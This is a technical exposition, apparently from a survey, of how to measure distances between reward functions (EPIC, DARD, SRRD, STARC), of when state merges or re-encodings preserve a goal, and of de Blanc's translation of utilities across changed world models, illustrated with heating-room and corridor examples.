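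All of these numbers depend on the chosen distributions. If the distributions give no weight to a state, the rewards there have no effect on the distance. Broad distributions also make the canonical form less sensitive to an error in a single reward. Gleave and colleagues calculate how much the correction terms change when one transition's reward is wrong. With 100 equally weighted states, four equally weighted actions and a discount of 0.9, they change by at most about one four-hundredth of the error. In principle the coverage distribution can differ from the distributions in the canonical form, but Skalse and colleagues warn that some of EPIC's theoretical results then fail.

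### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Suppose an agent follows a policy that is optimal for R_B when the true reward is R_A. Its regret is the return it loses, by R_A, compared with an optimal policy for R_A. For finite sets of states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ / (1 − γ) × (EPIC distance between R_A and R_B),

where ‖R_A‖₂ is the L2 norm of the true reward. The constant K describes how well the coverage distribution matches what the agents do. For every transition and every time step, K times the coverage weight must be at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at that time. If one of these policies uses a transition that has no coverage weight, no K is large enough and the guarantee disappears.

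Uniform coverage always works. In the heating room, it gives each of the 27 combinations of state, action and next state a weight of 1/27. No probability exceeds 1, so K = 27 is enough for any policy and any dynamics, and the bound therefore extends to untested environments. In general, K need be no larger than the number of states squared times the number of actions. Leaving out impossible transitions lowers K and tightens the bound, but risks excluding a transition that can happen.

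The bound is very loose. With K = 27 and γ = 0.9, the factor multiplying the norm and the distance is 4,320. At an EPIC distance of 0.1, the bound on regret is therefore 432 times the norm, which is more than any policy could lose in this room. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that regret, measured with either reward, shrinks to zero as the distance does. Gleave and colleagues extend this result to continuous states and actions for rewards that do not change too abruptly.

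But a large distance does not always mean a large regret. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same expected return, so regret is zero for every pair of rewards. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments.

### DARD: staying close to possible transitions

EPIC's canonical form needs a reward for every jump between two states, including jumps that the environment does not allow, such as the heating room going from 18 to 22 °C in one hour. A hand-written formula gives a sensible value for that jump, but a reward model's training data contains no such transition, so its output may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Since EPIC averages over many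 such jumps, the model's errors on them also affect the canonical form of ordinary transitions.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the dynamics to draw the next states. S' is now a state that can follow s, and S'' is a state that can follow s':

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

Shaping still cancels because the potentials of s, s', S' and S'' each appear twice, with opposite signs and the same power of γ. S' and S'' therefore no longer need the same distribution. The second step uses the same correlation as EPIC.

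One kind of impossible jump remains. In R(S', A, S''), the model draws S'' as a successor of s', and S'' may not be reachable from S'. For the move from 18 to 20 °C, S' can be 18 and S'' can be 22, which is again a jump of two steps. Wulfe and colleagues argue that such pairs are at least close to transitions that do occur. They accept that DARD, unlike EPIC, does not cover arbitrary changes in the dynamics, and they recommend it for physical settings where the dynamics will change little between learning and use.

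Skalse and colleagues make the more basic objection that DARD's canonical form, unlike EPIC's, is generally not a shaped version of the original reward, because the term R(S', A, S'') depends jointly on s and s' in a way that no difference of potentials can reproduce. It is therefore unclear whether DARD's transformed reward orders policies as the original does, and applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once. DARD was also published without a regret bound.

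The counterexample to DARD has three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Both rewards are 0 on every transition that can happen. On the impossible transitions, one reward is 1 for the first action and the other is 1 for the second. DARD assigns them a positive distance, although any agent would receive zero reward under both.

### SRRD: when most transitions are missing

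A data set may also lack transitions that are possible. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 pairs of a start and a destination, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) explain in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that EPIC's usual estimate adds up the rewards in the data and divides by the number of transitions that full coverage would provide, so a missing transition counts as a reward of 0.

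Suppose the data for the two-state world lack the transition from 1 to 1. The estimate of h(1) then drops from 0.5 to 0 for the original reward but stays at −1 for the shaped reward, whose missing value was 0. The transition from 1 to 0 now has a canonical value of 0.125 under the original reward and −0.5 under the shaped one, so shaping no longer cancels.

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, SRRD, averages over transitions that resemble those in the data. Let S₁ be successors of s', S₂ non-terminal successors of s, S₃ the states where sampled transitions begin, and S₄ their successors. Replacing EPIC's random states with these leaves a remainder of four potentials, one for each group. Nyanhongo and colleagues cancel it by adding four more averages, which use the successors of S₁ (called S₅) and of S₂ (called S₆):

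C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

Every potential again appears twice with opposite signs. Two of the averages, from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, pair states that need not follow one another, so many of these transitions will be missing from the data. But S₃ contains S₂, and S₄ contains S₁, so each average also covers some pairs that do follow one another, which the data are likely to include.

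The theoretical argument for SRRD is a bound on how much shaping remains after canonicalization. Let M be the largest absolute value of the potential and Z the largest absolute value of the unshaped reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues divide the remaining shaping by the largest value the canonical form could have, and prove that this ratio is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that the two samples are shaped versions of the same reward, that they contain the same transitions, and that almost no transitions between a state and its real successors are missing.

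SRRD's bound is half of DARD's because its denominator is twice as large. The denominator is the largest possible canonical value, which is Z times the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has eight terms while DARD has four. The theorem therefore does not show that SRRD leaves less shaping in absolute terms. The better evidence for SRRD is experimental.

### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

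EPIC, DARD and SRRD are designed to remove differences due to shaping and scale. When an environment's dynamics are known, successor redistribution also leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. For the heating room, EPIC's canonical form leaves 24 of a reward's 27 degrees of freedom, but only six can affect the ordering of policies. The other 18 still affect the correlation EPIC uses to compute distance.

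Skalse and colleagues describe a family of distances that remove both shaping and redistribution, called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Any member of the family takes three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Apply a linear function c that changes a reward only by shaping and redistribution, and that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ by nothing else.
2. Normalise. Divide c(R) by its size, according to some norm, unless it is zero everywhere.
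3. Measure. Take the distance between the two results, using a norm or any other metric that stays within constant factors of one.

Their main example of a canonicalisation is value-adjusted levelling. Choose any policy π, such as picking actions at random, and keep it fixed. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent follows π, calculated with the reward R itself. Then

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

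where S' is now drawn from the real dynamics after action a in state s. The average over S' levels out redistribution, which is why the result no longer depends on s'. The values act as a potential that absorbs shaping: if one shapes R with Φ, then V(s) falls by Φ(s), and the change in V cancels the change in R. What remains is the gain or loss from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

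The earlier example was a choice between a boiler that works with probability 0.8 and an electric heater. The original reward and the altered one, which is higher when the boiler fails, both average −0.4 for the boiler and −1 for the heater. If π picks each device half the time, V is −0.7 under both rewards. Both canonical forms are then 0.3 for the boiler and −0.3 for the heater, so the STARC distance is 0.

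The aged boiler averages −1.2 under the original reward and 0.8 under the altered one. The canonical form then has values of −0.1 and 0.1 for the original reward, and 0.9 and −0.9 for the altered one, so the two are exact opposites after normalisation. Skalse and Abate use a standard STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1. It takes the canonical form with the smallest L2 norm and halves the L2 distance between the normalised results. As the boiler ages, the distance between these two rewards rises from 0 to 1. A STARC distance therefore depends on the environment, and a distance of zero in one building is no evidence about the distance in another.

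### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues judge a distance d by two properties. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under rewards R₁ and R₂, and call the gap between the highest and lowest values of J₁ its range. The distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (range of J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

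If an agent switches from π₁ to π₂ because R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high, a small distance limits how much return it can lose under R₁. The definition covers every such switch, including those between two mediocre policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues' bound covers only optimal policies. It measures losses as a share of the range between the lowest and highest possible returns. In the heating room, returns run from −20 to 0, so switching from the thermostat to constant full heat, which lowers the return by 18, loses 90% of the range.

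Completeness is the converse of soundness. It requires a positive constant L such that any two rewards R₁ and R₂ have some pair of policies, with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), for which the loss J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) is at least L × (range of J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). It also requires the distance to be zero if neither reward distinguishes between any policies. Together, soundness and completeness make the distance between two rewards small if and only if optimising one cannot cause a large loss under the other.

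Every STARC distance has both properties. The proof of soundness starts from the normalised rewards. If they differ by at most δ on any transition, then any policy's two returns differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of a constant δ. So if one policy does at least as well as another under the first reward, it can do worse under the second by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The last step is to undo the normalisation. After shaping and redistribution are removed, the range of returns is a norm. Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, so the size of the canonical form is at most a constant times the range of returns.

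To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues use the discounted visit counts of policies. Return is a linear function of these counts, so each reward has a direction in the space of counts along which return rises fastest. The counts that policies can achieve fill a solid region that contains a small ball. If two rewards R₁ and R₂ have different directions, then two opposite points on the ball have the same return under R₂ but different returns under R₁. The wider the angle between the directions, the more return under R₁ falls from one point to the other, and a STARC distance also grows with that angle.

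Any two distances that are both sound and complete in the same environment agree up to constant factors that do not depend on the rewards. To see this, let d₁ and d₂ be two such distances, and let W be the worst loss for a given pair of rewards, as a share of the range. Completeness of d₁ means that L₁d₁ ≤ W, and soundness of d₂ means that W ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂. Swapping the roles gives d₂ ≤ (U₁/L₂)d₁. Any future distance with the same guarantees must therefore agree with STARC up to such factors.

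Skalse and colleagues call this essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards. That is fair for guarantees of this form, but the constants depend on the environment and may be large, and two STARC distances can give different rankings of which of two learned rewards is closer to the true one. The theorem does not establish which distance is better, and Skalse and colleagues leave open which one works best in practice.

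### The dispute over EPIC

EPIC is not complete. The two-state world has only one action and hence only one policy, so no reward can make an agent choose a worse policy, but EPIC still assigns a distance of 1 between the reward for entering state 0 and the reward for entering state 1. Even with more actions, EPIC assigns a positive distance to some pairs of rewards that rank all policies the same way under every dynamics. One such pair differs only by swapping the values 1 and 0.5 between two outcomes of one action.

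Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. Their proof takes a reward and its negative, shrinks both to near zero, and adds the same large redistribution term to each. That term does not affect expected return, so the two rewards still order policies in opposite ways. But it dominates their canonical forms, which become almost identical, so the EPIC distance falls towards zero.

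Suppose the redistribution term is 1 when the boiler works and −4 when it fails, which averages 0 at a reliability of 0.8, and the heater always gives 0. Reward P adds 0.01 for choosing the boiler, and reward N subtracts 0.01. The boiler then gives 1.01 or −3.99 under P and 0.99 or −4.01 under N. These values are nearly the same, and the EPIC distance between P and N is close to zero. But on average the boiler is better than the heater by 0.01 under P and worse by 0.01 under N, so an agent that optimises N chooses the heater and misses the entire gain available under P.

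This does not contradict Gleave and colleagues' bound, because the loss of 0.01 is small compared with the norm of P. Skalse and colleagues generalise the bound to any pair of policies, under any dynamics, and accept that EPIC satisfies it. But they argue that the norm is the wrong scale for judging the loss, because rewards that average out can make the norm large even when the range of returns that policies can achieve is tiny. If that range is only 0.01, a policy that loses 0.01 has the worst return possible.

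In EPIC's defence, it was designed to be valid without knowledge of the dynamics, and whether a term merely redistributes reward depends on the dynamics. The boiler is the better choice under P if its reliability is above 0.798, and under N if it is above 0.802. P and N therefore disagree only between those two figures, where the choice of device makes almost no difference in absolute terms. A distance near zero is sensible if the boiler's reliability is unknown, but badly wrong if it is known to be exactly 0.8.

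Skalse and colleagues do not regard the need for dynamics as a real limitation. Value-adjusted levelling requires only samples of what happens after each action, not a formula for the probabilities, and a developer can take those samples in the new environment where the reward will be used. This works if that environment already exists or a simulator represents it faithfully. But a developer who must approve a reward for buildings that nobody has visited yet can only use a distance that ignores the dynamics, which gives the weaker kind of guarantee.

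### The cost of value functions

Nyanhongo and colleagues raise a different objection, that value-adjusted levelling needs V. A developer can compute V exactly in a small environment, in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, but has to train a neural network to estimate it in a large one. Comparing rewards directly was supposed to avoid the computation needed to train policies, so they find it somewhat contradictory to add an iterative calculation that can require about as much. They restrict their own work to distances that need only averages over sampled transitions.

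The policy π stays fixed, however, so the comparison requires no search for a good policy and avoids the failures of exploration and optimisation that make trained agents hard to interpret. Skalse and colleagues add that one may compute V in a different environment, chosen to make the calculation easy, because any values that respond to shaping in the right way will cancel it. The averages over next states must still come from the environment of interest. The amount of computation also grows with the number of candidates, since V depends on the reward. Comparing fifty reward models with a true reward requires 51 value functions, each with its own estimation error.

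## Proofs for two encodings: renaming, merging and duplicating states

EPIC, DARD and STARC compare rewards that take the same inputs. A reward over Celsius readings and a reward over camera images take different inputs, so they can't be directly subtracted or correlated. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) addresses the same problem for value functions, which give the expected return from each state. It compares two value functions only after explicitly mapping both to a common set of states. The same rule works for rewards.

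### Pulling both rewards back to the same situations

Let W be a set of situations in the world, and let e₁ and e₂ be two encoders, each a function that turns a situation into a code. R₁ is a reward over the codes of e₁, and R₂ is a reward over the codes of e₂. To apply R₁ to a move from situation w to situation w' by action a, encode both situations and look up the reward of the coded move:

(e₁*R₁)(w, a, w') = R₁(e₁(w), a, e₁(w')).

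This is the pulled-back reward. Pulling back R₂ in the same way gives a second reward over W, so all the results for a single encoding apply to the pair. R₁ and R₂ express the same goal if their pulled-back versions are equivalent, meaning that they differ only by potential shaping on W and a positive factor.

For the heating controller, W is the set of room temperatures. The reward −|F − 68| pulls back to 1.8 times −|C − 20|, so the two are equivalent. The copied formula −|F − 20| pulls back to −|1.8C + 12|, which is not equivalent to either.

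Each situation in W must include enough detail to determine the output of both encoders. If one encoder is a camera whose image depends on the light, a situation has to specify the light as well as the temperature. The potential in the shaping term can depend on any of these details, including ones that one encoder discards.

### Renaming

A renaming gives every state exactly one new code. Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, define a relabelling as a one-to-one translation of the states, and of the actions available in each state, that keeps the probability of every next state and reward. They prove that the optimal policies of the original and relabelled processes correspond one to one. An agent in the original process can use a policy written in the new names by translating its current state, looking up the policy's action and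 translating that action back.

Their one-sentence proof is that the relabelling changes the names but not the structure. The argument also covers policies that aren't optimal, because any course of events has the same probability and rewards under either set of names. Every policy therefore keeps its expected return, and the ordering of all policies stays the same.

Changing how states are encoded can change what an action means, so actions need their own translation. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of balancing a pole on a cart. In a mirrored encoding, a pole that was falling to the right falls to the left, and the push that saves it also changes sides. A reward function that penalizes pushing left must therefore penalize pushing right instead.

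A renaming can still change the distance between two rewards if the weights do not follow the states. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, warn that with continuous states a "uniform" weighting depends heavily on how one parameterises them. For a vehicle whose speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second, a uniform distribution over speed puts half its weight on speeds below 5. Storing kinetic energy instead still gives each speed its own code, but a uniform distribution over energy puts only a quarter of its weight on speeds below 5, because energy grows with the square of speed. EPIC can therefore give two different distances for the same pair of goals. Choosing the weights over situations and carrying them through the encoder avoids this.

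### Merging states without losing the best policy

When an encoding merges states, a policy over the merged codes must treat all members of a group alike. The standard condition under which this costs nothing is the MDP homomorphism (MDP is short for Markov decision process), which Ravindran and Barto introduced in 2001. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, write it as a function f that sends each state s to a merged state, and a function gₛ for each state that sends its actions to merged actions. Two conditions must hold for every state s and action a:

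1. The expected reward R(s, a) equals the merged process's reward for taking gₛ(a) in f(s).
2. For each merged state, the probability of reaching it from f(s) by gₛ(a) equals the total probability of moving from s, by a, to any of its members.

Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a circular corridor with three positions, where the agent can step left or right. The reward is 0 for stepping into position 2 and −1 for any other step. Positions 1 and 3 are mirror images, so they can share a code if "right from 1" and "left from 3" both become "go to 2". The other step from 1 leads to 3, and the other step from 3 leads to 1, so both become "stay" in the merged process. From position 2, both directions lead into the merged pair, so they also become a single action.

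A policy for the merged process has to be lifted, or converted into a policy for the real corridor. The lifted policy gives each real action the probability of its merged action, divided by the number of real actions in that state that share that merged action. If the merged policy always goes to 2 and then leaves, the lifted policy steps right from 1, left from 3, and left or right from 2 with probability one half each. Panangaden and colleagues credit Ravindran and Barto with the proof that lifting an optimal policy gives an optimal policy. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proves that every lifted policy, optimal or not, has the same expected return from each real state as the merged policy has from the corresponding merged state.

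Zhang gives a short proof for merges that don't rename actions. The proof starts with any guess at the values of the merged states, then pulls it back by giving each original state its group's value. An update replaces each value with the expected reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Updating in the merged process and then pulling back gives the same result as pulling back first and updating in the original, because the rewards and the chances of landing in each group are the same in both. Repeated updates converge to the true values in both processes, so each original state has the same true value as its group.

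With continuous actions, infinitely many real actions may map to one merged action, so its probability can't be divided by their number. Panangaden and colleagues prove that a suitable lifted policy still exists under mild conditions on the action spaces. All these results are useful in practice because they let an agent learn in the smaller process, and *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) relies on them for that purpose.

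An older condition, bisimulation, requires merged states to match action by action. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes it as the special case of a homomorphism in which actions keep their labels. Bisimulation can't merge positions 1 and 3 of the corridor, because "right" earns 0 at position 1 and −1 at position 3. Joosten and Küfer criticize it for the same limitation in noughts and crosses, where rotating the board also rotates the moves.

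The theorems cover only policies lifted from the merged process. An agent that always steps right in the corridor goes to position 2 from position 1 but not from position 3. Its policy treats the two positions differently, so it has no counterpart in the merged process. A homomorphism preserves the ranking of the lifted policies and guarantees that one of them is optimal, but the merged process cannot be used to rank the always-right policy.

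### A test for whether a reward survives a merge

The reward condition is too strict for comparing goals. It requires merged states to have equal rewards, but shaping can make those rewards unequal without changing any optimal policy. The reward only needs to be equivalent to one that uses only the merged codes. EPIC's canonical form provides a test for this. The test does not come from the literature, but it can be derived in a few lines from the published definitions.

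Let φ(s) be the merged code of state s, and let actions keep their names. Two transitions are in the same group if they have the same action, their starting states share a code, and their next states share a code. A reward R is equivalent to a reward over the merged codes exactly when its EPIC canonical form C(R) is constant within every group.

Suppose first that C(R) is constant within every group. Then C(R) depends only on the merged codes and the action, so it is a reward over the merged codes. It is also equivalent to R, because EPIC's canonical form differs from the original reward only by shaping.

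Now suppose R is equivalent to a reward R̂ over the merged codes. Then R equals λ times the pulled-back R̂ plus shaping, for some λ > 0. The canonical form of R removes the shaping and leaves λ times the canonical form of the pulled-back R̂. That form is R̂(φ(s), a, φ(s')) plus averages that depend on s and s' only through their codes. The canonical form of R therefore has the same value on any two transitions in the same group.

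The proof works for any choice of EPIC's two distributions, even one that puts all its weight on a single reference state s₀ and a single action a₀. The canonical form is then

R(s, a, s') + γR(s', a₀, s₀) − R(s, a₀, s₀) − γR(s₀, a₀, s₀),

which needs four evaluations of the reward and no averaging. This is convenient for a formula written by hand. With a trained reward model it would be risky, since an error at the reference state would affect every value, and the values within a group would never match exactly anyway.

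DARD's canonical form could not replace EPIC's here because it averages over the real successors of each state, and two merged states may have successors in different groups. A reward that uses only the merged codes could then have a DARD form that varies within a group.

### A lamp that matters only through shaping

Suppose a room is either cold or warm and has a lamp that is either red or green. The merge drops the lamp's colour. Let γ be 0.5, and let the basic reward be 1 for ending the hour warm and 0 for ending it cold. One designer shapes the basic reward with a potential of 2 when the lamp is green and 0 when it is red. A second designer adds a bonus of 1 to the basic reward whenever the hour ends with a green lamp. The table shows the moves from cold to warm, which form one group if there is a single action. The canonical forms weight the four states equally.

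| Lamp before and after | Shaped reward | Canonical form | Reward with green bonus | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Red, green | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Green, red | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Green, green | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The shaped reward takes four different values on transitions that become a single move when the lamp is removed. Its canonical form is 0.5 on all of them and constant on each of the other groups, so one can rewrite the goal without the lamp. The reward with the green bonus fails this test, so no reward over "cold" and "warm" alone is equivalent to it, even though its raw form looks more regular.

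Baroncini and colleagues prove that shaping preserves a symmetry of the environment, such as swapping red and green, exactly when the potential has the same symmetry. A potential of 2 for green and 0 for red lacks this symmetry, so shaping with it makes the reward asymmetric but does not change the optimal policies. This explains why the plain reward condition fails for the shaped version.

Joosten and Küfer call this kind of symmetry hidden because it appears only after someone changes the reward without changing the optimal policies. Their example is a newsvendor who uses a forecast to decide how many papers to order each day. A paper costs 5 and sells for 7, unsold papers are worth nothing, and demand may be one below the forecast, equal to it or one above. If the forecasts for three successive days are 10, 20 and 15, the profits differ from day to day, so no two days can merge.

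They subtract from each day's profit what the vendor would have earned by ordering exactly the forecast. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on the actual order, so the best order stays the same. They also rename the orders as differences from the forecast. Ordering one extra paper then earns 2 if demand is one above the forecast and −5 otherwise, whether the forecast was 10 or 20. All the days now look alike, so they can share one code. If the three levels of demand are equally likely, the best order on every day is one below the forecast.

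Joosten and Küfer allow any change that keeps the optimal policies under the given dynamics, which is a wider class than shaping and scaling. The merge test can therefore miss cases that their definition admits. Suppose a coin toss sets the lamp's colour each hour, whatever the agent does, and a reward adds 1 for green and subtracts 1 for red. By the test, the reward depends on the lamp, but in this room the extra term averages zero for every action, so it is only successor redistribution and never affects behaviour. Merged codes that pass the test can express the goal under any dynamics, but those that fail may still be able to express it in a particular environment.

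### The dynamics must respect the merge too

A reward can pass the test while an agent that sees only the merged codes still does badly. Suppose the lamp now shows whether the boiler has gas. The room is at 18 °C, and the agent chooses once between the boiler and an electric heater. The boiler brings the room to 20 °C when the lamp is green, which is half the time, and does nothing when it is red. The heater always brings the room to 19 °C. The reward is the negative of the distance from 20 °C, which does not depend on the lamp, so it passes the test trivially.

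An agent that sees the lamp uses the boiler on green and the heater on red, and averages −0.5. An agent that sees only the temperature averages −1 with either device. The second condition for a homomorphism fails because two states with the same code lead to different temperatures when the agent uses the boiler.

This loss comes from merging the agent's observations. If only the reward's input omits the lamp, the agent can still see the lamp and act on its colour, so it loses nothing. The merge test is therefore enough when the new encoding feeds only the reward, but if the policy also has to run on that encoding, the dynamics need a separate check.

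*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) gives one merge that respects the dynamics and one that does not. The first uses a grid of three rows and three columns, where entering the right-hand column earns 1, and merges the cells of each column into one state. Stepping right, down and right from the top left corner earns 0, 0 and 1 in both the full grid and the merged one, where the step down leaves the state unchanged.

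Their other example has three states in a line and a single action. The agent moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, where it stays and earns a reward for each further step. Starting from state 1, the first reward always comes on the third step. Merging states 1 and 2 leaves the reward condition intact, since the agent earns nothing in either. But in each recorded run from state 1, the merged state leads once to itself and once to state 3, so a model fitted to these runs gives each transition a probability of one half. That model predicts a reward on the second step with probability one half, although this never happens.

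The fitted probabilities also depend on how the data were collected. If half the runs start in state 2, the merged state leads back to itself only one time in three. Lehnert and Littman show that when the members of a merged state behave differently, the fitted probabilities generally depend on how often the agent visits each member. Vereecken and colleagues therefore describe such a merge as allowing a range of merged processes, one for each weighting of the members.

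A homomorphism is sufficient but not necessary for a merge to be usable. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proves that every homomorphism meets the paper's standard for a usable abstraction. It also constructs a process and a merge that meet the standard although no homomorphism connects them. So a merge that fails the two conditions loses this guarantee, but it may still do no harm.

### Duplicated states and the EPIC distance

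Storing one state under several codes is the reverse of merging states. For example, camera images taken in different light can show the same temperature, and grouping the images by temperature merges them again. The merge test therefore also shows whether a reward over images is equivalent to a reward over temperature. For the two to be equivalent, the canonical form of the image reward must not vary with the light.

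Duplicating states causes a different problem when measuring the distance between two rewards that are not equivalent. The following calculation, like the merge test, is new but uses only Gleave and colleagues' definitions. It uses the earlier world with two states, 0 and 1, one action, a γ of 0.5 and equal weights. Reward A gives 1 for every transition that ends in state 1, including staying there. Reward B gives 1 only for moving from 0 to 1.

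Suppose state 1 is now stored under two codes, and both rewards treat the copies alike. A uniform distribution over the three codes gives state 1 a weight of 2/3. The table shows the canonical forms before and after the change, with the copies' weights added together.

| Move | Weight, one code each | A | B | Weight, two codes for state 1 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −3/8 | 1/9 | −2/3 | −4/9 |
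| 0 to 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 1 to 0 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 1/8 | 2/9 | −2/3 | 2/9 |
| 1 to 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 4/9 | 1/3 | −1/9 |

When each state has one code, the correlation between A and B is 0.447, which gives the EPIC distance already reported for this pair, 0.526. When state 1 has two codes, the weighted products of the last two columns sum to exactly zero. The correlation is therefore 0 and the distance is √(1/2), or 0.707, even though the world and the goals are the same.

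The canonical forms agree in sign on moves out of state 0 and disagree on moves out of state 1, so any extra weight on state 1 increases the distance between the rewards. Extra codes for state 0 reduce it.

| Codes for state 0 | Codes for state 1 | Distance, equal weight per code | Distance, equal weight per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.369 | 0.526 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.707 | 0.526 |
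| 1 | 9 | 0.938 | 0.526 |

Adding enough copies of one state or the other can bring the distance arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. In the last column, however, the copies of a state share its weight. With two codes for state 1, each copy gets half of state 1's original weight, and the distance returns to 0.526.

The number of codes per state can change which of two learned rewards looks better. Let A be the true reward, and let a third reward, D, give 1 only for staying in state 1. With one code per state, D is at distance 0.290 from A and B is at 0.526, so D looks better. With three codes for state 0 and equal weight per code, D is at 0.416 and B is at 0.298, so B looks better. Adding actions that the rewards ignore doesn't change these distances, so the problem can also occur in worlds with more than one action.

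A remains at distance 0 from any equivalent reward, however many codes there are, even if the shaping potential gives the two copies of state 1 different values. If the weighting covers every transition, whether the distance is exactly 0 therefore depends only on the goals, but the size of a nonzero distance, such as 0.3 or 0.7, also depends on how the encoding divides up the world.

Jenner and colleagues call uniform weights "somewhat canonical" for discrete states and object to them mainly in the continuous case. The calculation gives a reason for caution in the discrete case too. Their own canonical form is the shaped version of a reward with the smallest weighted L2 norm. It requires the user to specify a weight for every state and transition, so the choice is explicit.

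To split a state's weight among its copies, we need to know which codes are copies. This is easy for a hand-made table of states, but camera images require a decoder from image to state. In a data set of recorded transitions, the weights depend on how often each state appears. If there are nine images of the warm room for every image of the cold one, the distance shifts just as it would if the warm room had nine codes.

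## Translating a reward when no exact map between encodings exists

Pulling two rewards back to the same situations requires knowing those situations and how each encoding describes them. But an agent that revises its model of the world has only its old model and its new one, and often neither is a renaming or an exact merge of the other. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the agent's model of its environment, and the goal is a utility function that assigns a value to each state of that model. When the agent adopts a new ontology, the new states have no values until someone translates the utility function.

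Suppose an agent that uses a classical physics model has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The old definition of temperature no longer refers to anything in the model.

### Maps that let each model simulate the other

De Blanc's method applies to models that have finitely many hidden states and share the same actions and sensor readings. In each model, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action x, and a matrix A contains the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

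The translation φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average old utility under that distribution. For example, if φ gives probability 0.5 to an old state with utility 1 and 0.5 to an old state with utility 0, the new state has utility 0.5.

To find a good φ, the method also looks for a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse despite its name. Together, the two maps should let each model simulate the other. One can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the current state with φ, applying the action in the old model and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. The maps should also preserve what the agent expects to see. This gives four requirements:

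- φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ is close to T₁ˣ for every action x.
- φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ is close to T₀ˣ for every action x.
- A₀φ is close to A₁.
- A₁φ⁻¹ is close to A₀.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how close two distributions are. It is zero when they are equal, and infinite when the approximation gives zero probability to something that can happen. A program adds up the divergences and adjusts both maps to minimize the total. If the new model only renames the old states, the correct translation of names brings the total to zero. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible, so the list above follows the paper's prose.)

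### The corridor with a fifth place

An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. No exact map exists between the two models, because crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four.

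de Blanc ran a hill-climbing program, which keeps making small changes that reduce the total, ten times from random starting points. The table gives the best φ it found. The last column applies the same φ to a goal that the paper does not consider, standing at the third of the four old places.

| New place | Old place under φ | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old place 3 |
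|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1, and all other places have 0. This is because place 5 is the only new place where the agent's sensors detect the right end, so translating place 5 into anything but the old right end increases the divergence.

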